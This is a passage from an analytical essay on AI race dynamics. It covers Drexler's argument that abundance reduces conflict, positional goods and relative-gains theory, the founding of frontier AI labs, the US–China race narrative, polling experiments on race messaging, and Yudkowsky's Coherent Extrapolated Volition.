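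By the same arithmetic, abundance also makes a rival more willing to yield. If one actor demands 90% of 1,000 units, its rival can give in and still gain 7.6 doublings. If resisting brings either an equal split or a return to the start, the rival does better by resisting only when its chance of success is above about 77%. With a total of 1.5 units, giving in would leave the rival poorer than before, so it would resist at any odds. Abundance therefore makes the greedy actor more afraid of failing, but it also makes failure less likely. For greed to stay risky, rivals have to resist for some reason besides material gain, such as anger at unfairness or fear of what a dominant actor would do next.

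### Why rivals would have to see it coming

Drexler says all this depends on the prospects and their implications being "understood in advance". He puts normal growth in the world economy at around 3.5% a year. At that rate, the economy takes about 12 years to grow by 50% and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold, so no government has ever had to consider thousandfold growth. AI could bring such growth within the period that decision-makers plan for, but it can affect their choices only if they expect it.

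A footnote to the essay makes the condition stricter by requiring that decision-makers face, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion rather than a series of small ones. Seventeen successive rises of 50% multiply resources almost a thousandfold, but rivals who look only one rise ahead will face the first column of the table every time. They may fight over each increment without ever comparing a fair share of the whole with a failed attempt to take it all. This is an argument for planning before AGI exists, while the entire gain is still ahead.

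Drexler also admits in the footnote that the logarithmic scale is a poor guide to what people want. He compares doubling an income of $100,000 a year to $200,000 with doubling one of $100 million to $200 million. The scale gives both doublings equal value, but most people would care far more about the first. Correcting this error would strengthen his conclusion, because somebody looking ahead from today's income would value the step from 500 units to 900 even less than the table implies.

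Some actors could depart from the scale in the opposite direction. A movement that wants to spread its way of life across as many planets as possible might value the 900th unit as much as the first. For such an actor, the tolerable chance of failure falls only from 71% at a total of 1.5 to 44% at 1,000, so it would take risks that someone who wants a comfortable life would refuse. Drexler's argument works best with people whose wants are easy to satisfy, and it is unclear how many of those leading a race for superintelligence are like that.

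Announcing a bigger prize also need not intensify the race if the loser is certain to get a fixed proportion of it. In the contest model, effort depends on the gap between winning and losing, and a 90–10 split keeps that gap at 3.2 doublings however large the total becomes. If the loser instead stays at 0.5 units and the winner takes all the growth, the gap widens from 1 doubling at a total of 1.5 units to 11 doublings at a total of 1,000 units.

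In 2018, Drexler thought serious policy-makers could not yet discuss the prospect of abundance, because what engineers knew to be possible sounded like science fiction and more credible scenarios were not ambitious enough. He suggested talking about milder versions that raise the same issues, such as very cheap solar power instead of energy on the scale of the solar system. Experts could then draft agreements through track-two diplomacy (talks between people who do not formally represent their governments). He wanted these drafts to appeal to the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor, each in their own terms.

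Governments might treat the results as relevant only to unlikely contingencies. But Drexler expected reality to give them a "hard shove" once AI was visibly about to transform production. He thought existing policies would then look absurd and officials would turn to whatever alternative was ready, and each institution would know that the others had seen it too. This is a plausible account of how policy changes in a crisis, but it assumes that the shove would discredit arms races. Officials who see a rival about to gain enormous power could just as easily conclude that they should have started racing earlier.

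### What stays scarce

Abundance can only settle conflicts over things that become abundant. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) counts a good as scarce if its price is above zero, and expects such scarcity to last forever. Somebody will always have to decide, for instance, whether to spend $100 million on a new AI model or on feeding hungry people. Land on Earth will probably become more expensive as the economy grows, because nobody can make more of it. *AI and the Economy* (2026) expects AI to make analysis, design and other knowledge work much more plentiful, while physical resources, energy and human time remain limited.

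Jens Jørund Tyssedal, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, is more pessimistic. In *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026), he argues that AI cannot bring social harmony by creating abundance, and that every earlier vision of abundance has also been false. If people's interests still conflict, they will still have incentives to misuse powerful AI against each other.

In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs a definition of "positional goods" from the examples given by Fred Hirsch, who coined the term in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth* but never clearly defined it. Tyssedal defines them as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Some are naturally scarce, such as beautiful landscapes and paintings by Old Masters. Other goods are positional for social reasons. A status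 symbol stops working once everyone owns it, and an undiscovered tourist destination changes when tourists arrive. Hirsch also included leadership jobs because he thought people enjoy sharing leadership less than having it to themselves.

People's access to these goods depends on their rank in something else, usually wealth or qualifications. Three attractive jobs go to the three best-qualified applicants, however good the fourth is. Making everyone richer or better educated doesn't create a fourth job, and it may leave people worse off, because they spend more years in education to compete for the same three.

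Hirsch borrowed part of this from the economist Roy Harrod, who distinguished wealth that everyone could have from wealth that only a minority ever could. Harrod's examples of the second kind included a home in the best part of New York, as well as mansions and private parks, which need many servants. AI could shift that boundary by giving everyone robots that do the work of a large household staff, but homes in the best part of New York would be as hard to get as before.

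In the two-actor example, suppose half of what an actor values comes from goods that never grow, such as land and rank, and that its share of these always matches its share of everything else. An equal split of 1,000 units is then worth 4.98 doublings to it, half as much as before, because its land and rank stay the same. A successful grab still adds 0.85 doublings, so the actor can tolerate a 15% chance of failure, compared with 8% before. If nine tenths of what it values never grows, it can tolerate 46%. Drexler's argument weakens as rivals care more about positional goods, but it fails completely only for a rival who cares about nothing else.

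Drexler replies that some desires have a natural limit, and that information is non-rivalrous, so one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. On status, he told his London audience that he was serious in suggesting the existing order could survive, with billionaires staying on top and building starships while the world's poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft.

Keeping the existing order might reassure those at the top, but it offers less to a company in second place, or to a rising state, which may be racing because it wants the order to change. Drexler also concedes that people who value power over others remain a problem. This concession matters a lot for AGI because control over the most capable systems is one of the main things at stake, and one party can have more of it only if others have less.

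### States that compare themselves with each other

Realist scholars of international relations think governments are bound to make such comparisons. Because no world government protects states from each other, they argue, a state that gains from an agreement must worry about a partner that gains more, since the partner may later use its advantage. Joseph Grieco defended this view in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), arguing that more optimistic theorists misunderstood how anarchy makes states less willing to cooperate.

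Drexler's argument would not sway a state that cared only about relative gains. An equal split leaves that state level with its rival whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000, while a successful 90% grab puts it ahead by nine to one. If the only penalty for failure were a return to the start, it would attempt the grab at any odds. A more moderate state might subtract half of its rival's doublings from its own. That state can tolerate a 29% chance of failure when the total is 1,000, compared with 87% when the total is 1.5. Abundance therefore still restrains it, but much less than it restrains a state that looks only at its own holdings.

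Snidal (1991) agrees in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states. He argues that it matters much less if the two were not already in a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. The stag hunt from the previous section illustrates the first point. Each developer gets 3 if both show restraint, while one that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. If a developer subtracts a fraction k of its rival's payoff from its own, joint restraint is worth 3 − 3k and racing alone is still worth 2. The developer therefore prefers joint restraint until k passes one third, when the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

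Cooperation is easier among more than two parties because two that cooperate can both pull ahead of a third, so a party that refuses a good deal falls behind someone else. This is somewhat reassuring where several AI companies compete. But the United States and China are closer to the two-state case, in which Snidal accepts that concern about relative gains is a real obstacle to cooperation.

In a 1993 exchange with Snidal and Robert Powell, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case. Powell had proposed in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that the two camps should stop explaining their differences by what they assume states want. In his model, how much a state cares about relative gains depends on its circumstances. Grieco called this constructive but thought Powell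 had left out other reasons for states to care about them.

Powell's approach fits Drexler's argument better than Snidal's does. If states watch each other's gains mainly because they fear attack, making attack much harder should make them care less about who gets more, but it won't if they simply want to be ahead of the others.

### Security and "coercive cooperation"

Fear of attack alone could undo the thousandfold case. A rival left with 100 units is two hundred times richer than before, but it faces an actor with 900. If a nine-to-one lead in resources amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, the richer actor can take the 100 units too. In his 2024 essay, Drexler answers that states could be secure despite very unequal resources, but he leaves the details for further investigation.

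He returned to the subject in May 2025 in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. His essay *Coercive Cooperation* describes two great powers that can each seek either defensive stability or domination. These are his payoffs for one of them:

| | The rival cooperates | The rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 95 | −100 |
| It seeks domination | 100 | Somewhere between −100 and 100 |

Drexler values domination at 100 and cooperation at 95, a small gap because the extra resources hardly matter after a huge expansion. He writes that well-informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate. But by his numbers, a state that is sure of its rival's cooperation still does better by betraying it. If an arms race gives each side an even chance of winning 100 or losing 100, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust is not enough to secure cooperation.

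The argument could still hold because the rival may discover a secret bid for domination and respond. If it does so in time, the result is an arms race, with an average value of 0. The bid is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 5%, so inspections that catch one cheat in ten would be enough to deter it. Drexler admits in a footnote that his 5-point gap between winning and sharing rests on material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or recovering sacred territory. If victory were worth 150, a state could accept up to a 44% chance of discovery.

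Drexler argues that the two powers fail to cooperate because they believe cooperation is technically impossible. Neither will accept subordination, and neither thinks that both could be secure at once, so an arms race looks like the only realistic option. He proposes that advanced AI could design and mass-produce weapons useful only for defence, and develop ways to verify this without exposing legitimate secrets. He follows the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states feel less threatened by each other's weapons when they can tell defensive ones from offensive ones and when defence has the advantage.

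In coercive cooperation, a power that sees the benefits of sharing presses one that still wants superiority to accept an arrangement that benefits both. Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. A threat is a promise to punish, which may not be believable if the punishment also hurts the one who delivers it. A warning describes what will follow anyway. For example, a country needs no special credibility when it tells an invader that it will defend itself. Drexler's warning is that an uncontrolled AI arms race could destroy both countries. He expects some officials on the other side to agree, and he thinks arms manufacturers could be won over too, since building the defences would give them plenty of work.

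The plan is weakest when the second power refuses. If a state understands the offer and still refuses, Drexler would take that as a sign of possible hostility, and he regards a military build-up by the first power as a natural response. But the second power might refuse because it doubts that the defences will work or suspects the inspectors of spying, and it would then see the build-up as proof that it was right. The monitoring itself could also be frightening. Drexler gives the example of AI that watches gene synthesis everywhere to prevent engineered pandemics, and he acknowledges that power on that scale suggests dystopia.

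Drexler proposes redirecting the arms race towards defence, using capabilities the race has produced. He does not call for slower AI development. Two states that accepted his whole argument would have less to fear from coming second, but they would also have another reason to want very capable AI soon, because both the abundance and the defences depend on it.

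## Have visions of AGI and talk of a race sped up its development?

Drexler's vision could give states a reason to hurry, and something similar may already have happened with companies. Since 2010, founders have described what AGI could do for the world, raised money to build it and hired people who wanted the same thing. Showing that their visions sped up AGI's development would require evidence that people acted because of those visions and that AI would otherwise have advanced more slowly. Emails, speeches and budgets can support the first claim, but the second has to be inferred because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the visions.

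### One laboratory after another

DeepMind's founders started the company in London in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought it in 2014. In 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. The two men and several others founded OpenAI that December, and the email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against it.

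Altman had a hopeful vision of AI that belonged to everyone, but the reason he gave for starting OpenAI at once was that Google would otherwise build AGI first. The vision probably mattered more for recruiting people and for choosing a non-profit.

The same court records show that a common aim does not guarantee trust. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, but pointed out that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI would let him become a dictator himself. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

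Anthropic began in much the same way, when researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace of progress left to start their own company, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2023 Anthropic argued that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, so an organisation that cares about safety has to build some.

These motives are well documented, and they led to three more companies at the frontier. In the contest model, total effort rises with the number of players, so the founders probably sped up AGI. But Google already had DeepMind, a lot of money and many of the best researchers, and it might have reached today's systems by itself a year or two later. Fear of rivals also explains the founders' stories at least as well as love of the future they described. The founders and their rivals already agreed that AGI could be wonderful, but the founders lacked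 confidence in whoever was ahead.

### Futures shared on the winner's terms

By 2024, some of the best-known visions of AGI included a plan for winning. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, looks forward to cures for most diseases and rapid growth in poor countries as well as rich ones. He also sets out what he calls an entente strategy, which Transformer says he credited to a draft from RAND. A group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to key chips. In Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies in exchange for AI's economic benefits, or else face a superior military equipped with AI. Amodei's own version is slightly less demanding, requiring adversaries to give up competing with the democracies.

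Everyone can eventually share in Amodei's future, but the democracies set the conditions, and those conditions affect how hard other governments race. Suppose a government values winning at 100 and its share of the benefits after losing at 40. If it would have to give up something worth 30 to get that share, losing is really worth 10 to it. The gap between winning and losing is then 90, only slightly smaller than the 100 it would be if the winner offered nothing. The country's citizens might be delighted to accept the conditions, but they don't decide how hard it races.

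The order of events is also a problem. The rivals first lose access to chips, and they receive an offer only after they have fallen behind. A Chinese official reading the essay in 2024 would have found a description of being outpaced, followed by a promise about how the winners would behave. That might understandably not have been reassuring, although there is no record of how such officials reacted. Amodei has not treated the essay as a case for speed regardless of the consequences, and in September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down.

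Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put much more weight on the dangers of losing the race. In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, he warned that China's rulers would come to see how much AGI mattered, and that free countries might not survive losing to them. He wanted the United States to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy capacity. Once it was clearly going to win, he wanted it to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation.

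Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to lead partly for safety. He argued that the country could "cash in" some of a healthy lead and use the time to make superintelligence safe. The race model partly supports this idea, because the limit on a leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so a larger lead allows more safety. But he also warned that a rival's victory would mean lasting tyranny, and such warnings raise enmity. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the limit falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

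*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* criticizes the other steps of the plan. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in the paper that China might start a preventive war before the United States finished, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. They also doubt that the US government would use its lead to work on safety. The Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would share human aims.

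In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a letter dated 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg promises wider sharing than either of them. He wants everyone to have a personal superintelligent agent, a tutor and tools for inventing things and starting businesses. Billions of people would get free versions, and anyone who wants more computing power would bid for it in an auction. He says this would direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but it would go to whoever pays most, so access would be only partly equal.

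He argues that AI should be distributed widely so that competing interests keep each other in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases without being in the right, but if everyone had one, courts would work better than they do today. He applies the same reasoning to hackers, businesses and AI labs, and he would like several labs to have models with different values.

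Zuckerberg concludes from this that it matters who comes first, though it could also have been a reason to care less. He writes that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, so if they lead, institutions will gain power over individuals, whereas a lead by Meta would favour individuals. He also wants the leading systems to encode American values, and he supports export controls and actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." He calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" and says that delaying American releases by a month could be a significant risk. People in China could presumably use Meta's open models, but the letter mentions their government and laboratories only as competitors.

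He also argues that once AI can improve itself, a laboratory that doesn't devote a lot of computing power to this will fall behind one that does. A self-improving system might get a hundred times more intelligence out of the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and others build enough capacity to keep up in self-improvement while still using most of their computing to serve individuals. Here the vision itself requires more development, because if power must stay balanced and any participant could suddenly pull ahead, everyone has to keep advancing.

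The letter does allow for some restraint. Zuckerberg thinks taking longer over safety might be right if American laboratories had a lead of more than a few months. He wants laboratories to coordinate if a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behaviour, and he has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models. He also proposes giving the government unfinished models so that it can repair weak computer systems before the models are released.

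The best evidence on whether any of these writings sped up AGI development concerns Aschenbrenner. Shortly after publishing, he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Its investors may have learned from him where the profits would be, and investment in chip makers and power companies makes it easier for them to expand. But the fund is small compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. Meta and Anthropic were already building frontier models when their chief executives explained what these were for, so the spending may have prompted the explanations rather than resulted from them.

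### Who promoted the race with China?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, were among the first to ask what talk of a race might do, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of such talk from those of an actual race, but worried that both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or raise the risk of conflict. They also explored ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration instead. They thought the competition itself was real, since companies were fighting over a small pool of researchers and China had just announced ambitious national goals.

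In 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim traced who had promoted the US–China version of the race story and what they wanted from it. Liu's account in Transformer dates American fears to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report she cites, Altman warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that he was using the claim as a sales pitch. In 2015, Altman had himself suggested a Manhattan Project for AI.

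Others also used the story of a race with China to argue for less regulation and more government support for AI. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put Americans behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more to counter the Chinese threat. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before release, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and gave beating China as a reason for building data centres faster, expanding government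 use of AI and relaxing copyright limits on training data.

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." These people stood to gain, but that does not show that they were lying, and Liu accepts that some are true believers. Rendall and his colleagues see an old pattern in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in confrontation exaggerate a foreign threat. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, by the research group AI Now Institute, argues that presenting AI development as an arms race wins American AI firms the patronage of their own government and perhaps of others.

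Some of the promoters had nothing to sell. Around 2022 and 2023, Liu writes, officials in the Biden administration adopted the idea that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Former employees of research institutes concerned with AI's dangers helped design the restrictions on chip exports to China. Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks, funded two of the institutes that Liu thinks shaped this policy. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

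In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes. This was only a recommendation, and under Trump several senior officials rejected its premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

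The Biden and Trump administrations both said that America had to win the AI race, but they defined winning differently. Biden's officials wanted to deny China advanced chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that victory meant the world running on American technology, and he preferred Chinese AI on American chips to Chinese AI on Chinese ones. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed with Sacks, while Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, but both companies also said that America had to win.

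Talk of a race with China can justify both restricting chip exports and allowing them, so it can't explain much about either policy. Its effect may be to make a slowdown hard to propose. Tighter controls, looser controls, military contracts and faster construction all leave American developers free to go as fast as they like, while anyone who suggests slowing them down has to explain why China wouldn't benefit. Still, belief in a race doesn't always prevent regulation. Biden's officials believed in it, yet his executive order on AI placed demands on American companies that Sacks said had hamstrung them. Trump revoked the order on his first day.

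The evidence for faster development is therefore uneven. The extra $1 billion in the Pentagon's request over three years is documented, but it is tiny beside the hundreds of billions that American companies are putting into data centres. Looser regulation could matter more, though estimating its effect requires guessing what the rules would have been and how much they would have slowed development. California's governor, for instance, vetoed SB 1047 but gave reasons other than China. Export controls, which resulted from talk of a race, have probably delayed some developers, at least at first. Zuckerberg credits them with slowing foreign laboratories.

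### What China says it wants

China may not be trying to reach AGI first, in which case talk of a race has led another country to compete against an opponent with a different goal. Liu thinks this is close to the truth. China's most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The national planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed societies without giving any country permanent control over the rest.

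China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." Liu reads this as cautious and uncommitted. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could mean software useful in many sectors. Liu also considers concentrating the country's computing power necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI, and Beijing has not tried to do this.

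The chief executives of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, however, have all said they want to build AGI. Liu answers that they invest a fraction of what Western laboratories do, and notes that Zhipu had raised around $2 billion. That shows a lack of money more than a lack of ambition, and American chip restrictions partly caused the shortage. Some prominent Chinese scientists do favour a different route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

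*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes more cautiously that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". A secret programme would look the same from outside, but the three scholars do not yet see the level of secrecy and control over technology around AI that there was in the atomic race. They add that the United States has not raced consistently either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it believed that the first country to AGI will rule the world.

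A national plan is decent evidence of what a government wants its ministries to do in the next few years, but weaker evidence of what that government would do if American companies appeared to be months from superintelligence. Rendall and his colleagues expect that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. If they're right, the AI+ plan's silence is evidence of a chance to avoid a race, but that chance could disappear.

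### Testing the message

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at GovAI, an Oxford research group on AI governance, ran one of the few experiments on how messages about an AI race affect people. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how they randomly divided 2,000 American adults into four groups and told everyone that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The first group read nothing more. The second read a nationalist text, with a leaked memo claiming that China's own "Manhattan Project" had put it on a path to getting there first. The third read about the risk of accidents and escalation to nuclear war, with a warning from Musk about a third world war. The fourth read the same account of the dangers, followed by Stephen Hawking's warning about AI and his hope that researchers could create it for the good of the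 world.

Everyone then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this worsened the arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The full report, GovAI (2019), gives these answers:

| Text | People | Agree: invest in military AI | Disagree: invest in military AI | Agree: cooperate with China |
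|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further text | 510 | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% |
| War risk | 493 | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% |

Only the war-risk text had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%", which probably refers to the average answer. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), leaving out people who didn't know, the average fell from 0.62 to 0.43, or by a bit under a third. The figure can't mean 27 percentage points, since the share who agreed fell by only about 3, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. Much of the movement was into disagreement, which rose by 6 points.

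The nationalist text did not make people more eager for military AI. If anything, slightly fewer agreed. This is not good evidence against the theory that race talk drives public demand for racing, because the comparison group had also just read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment measured only the effect of adding a paragraph of nationalism to the race story. Measuring the effect of the story itself would have required a fifth group that was told nothing about a race.

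The common-humanity text comes closest to a shared vision, and it changed neither answer by more than chance would. People who read it were less opposed to military investment than those who read the war-risk text, although both texts described the same dangers. Its hopeful ending may have softened the warning. But the speakers also differed, and Musk's prediction of a world war was much more specific than Hawking's remarks, so the design can't separate these explanations.

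Many respondents saw no conflict between cooperation and more military investment. The correlation between support for the two was only −0.05, and 29% of those who wanted cooperation wanted both. This gives politicians room to pursue either policy or both. Respondents also already tended to think well of China's chances, with 53% rating its AI research above average or best in the world, compared with 46% for American research.

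A later poll is more worrying. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about AI weapons in the spring of 2025, and 39% supported developing them while 48% were opposed. When the question supposed that another country was already building such weapons, support rose to 53%, and strong support roughly doubled to 25%. The poll did not repeat Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, and people may judge weapons very differently from AGI. But it does isolate the effect of believing that a rival has already started. At least one American in seven seems to want these weapons only if a rival is building them, like a player in a stag hunt who would rather hold back if the other did. A mistaken belief that China was building them would be enough to change these people's minds.

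Voters don't set the pace of AI development, though. Neither survey reached the few hundred executives, investors and officials who do, and these people have more information than the public and much more at stake.

### Would the race have happened anyway?

Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, considers the competition real. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, with only financial and physical limits on either. On this view, stories about AGI do little to drive the races. Companies compete because the leading ones earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and the superpowers compete because each fears what the other could do with better technology.

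This is persuasive in the case of companies. OpenAI's founders were already trying to beat Google in 2015, two years before the China story spread in Washington. The ambition to build AGI was also widespread. Rendall and his colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, and American lobbying can have prompted few of them. Once chatbots began to make money, ordinary competition for customers would have pushed companies to release better models quickly, even without visions of AGI. Visions therefore most plausibly had an effect early on, before there were profits to compete for. People gave money and years of work to DeepMind and OpenAI when the only return on offer was a distant and improbable future, and the founders had little to show them except a description of it.

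Between states, the effects of talk are harder to separate from the effects of actions. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American technology controls and China's responses feed each other. As Washington restricts more, a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly even over Taiwan. This can happen without anyone in Beijing having a view on AGI, because losing access to chips hurts China whatever it wants them for. But the controls came partly from officials who did believe in a decisive race to AGI. Talk of a race may therefore have helped bring about the controls in 2022, and the controls could now sustain the rivalry even if that talk stopped.

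Sir Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war at King's College London, offers a reason why this is so common. His essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) shows how domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as real strategic need does. Security rivalry and the race narrative can therefore both explain a race. Rivalry makes the narrative plausible, contractors and politicians find it useful, and the resulting policies give the other side something real to fear.

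So far, the most direct testimony about harm concerns cooperation more than speed. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the conference that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders shared a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks about AI. Anyone who brought a shared vision to those talks would also have to address the chip controls, because a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why, if both countries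 wanted the same future, the United States was restricting China's means of reaching it.

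## Can people who want different futures agree on one?

Even if negotiators settled the dispute over chips, they would still need a future that both sides wanted. A detailed vision can inspire people and help them decide what to build, but each detail gives somebody a reason to reject it. People accept a vague vision more easily because they fill the gaps with their own wishes, but that also means it may not guide what anyone builds.

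One point of disagreement is whether people should keep political control once AI is far more capable than they are. Altman and Brockman think they must. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that Pope Leo has drawn attention to the challenge of preserving human dignity, and that Musk expects a superintelligence to make every meaningful decision while people live like its pet labradors. All of them could sign a statement that AI should serve humanity, since an AI ruler might serve humanity very well. A statement that elected people have the final say over every AI system would settle the question, but anyone who looked forward to AI rule would refuse to sign it.

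To see how this affects a race, suppose a developer values winning at 100, losing to a rival that keeps people in control at 80, and losing to one that hands control to AI at 10. If it thinks the rival is equally likely to do either, losing is worth 45 on average, which is 55 less than winning. That gap stays at 55 if the rival signs the vague statement, because the rival could sign it whatever it intended. If the rival believably accepts the precise one, the gap falls to 20. If the rival refuses, the developer learns that the rival was planning to hand over control, and the gap grows to 90. Asking for a precise promise is therefore a gamble, unless the discussion changes what the rival plans to do.

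People have tried to avoid this gamble by agreeing on something other than the final society.

### Let AI work out what people want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving the first superintelligence a procedure for finding out what humanity wants. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his "volition", what he would want if he knew the facts, is B.

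The AI would make this kind of correction for everyone, working out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and had grown up further together into the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agree. This is more complicated than a majority vote because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to make something specific happen. It would leave options open where humanity's later choices are unpredictable.

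Yudkowsky meant this as an "initial dynamic", a set of rules for the AI to start with. Humanity's extrapolated wishes could then replace the rules with a constitution, a legislature or something else. One of his stated aims was to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic."

He illustrates this with imaginary al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a safe superintelligence and afraid of ruining the future of Islam by mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew with the same job. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They would have to advise him to distrust his present opinions, work out what a wiser version of himself would want, and include the rest of the world. The programmers should then follow the same advice themselves.

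Each side can accept this because it expects wiser people to agree with it. Suppose two developers with incompatible values each think the procedure has a 70% chance of favouring their own values. Both would prefer it to a race that each has an even chance of winning. At least one of them is too optimistic, but the agreement holds as long as neither finds out which. Yudkowsky seems to recognise this. When he discusses letting someone check the predicted outcome before the AI acts, he wants the terrorists to put safeguards around the check so that they don't discover that "we'll all end up as atheists" and start to meddle.

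The main objection is that rivals could fight over the procedure instead. Someone has to decide how far to extrapolate people's wishes and what to do about infants, whose wishes might lead to a future their parents wouldn't recognise. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable starting rules might lead to different final results, and that the programmers' choices could have a huge impact on humanity's future. He asks whether cautious, well-meaning AI projects would have anything left to fight over, and answers that he doesn't know. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: human values may never converge, and nobody knows how to build it. Yudkowsky considered his essay on the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because he had confused a good way to start an AI with a description of a nice place to live.

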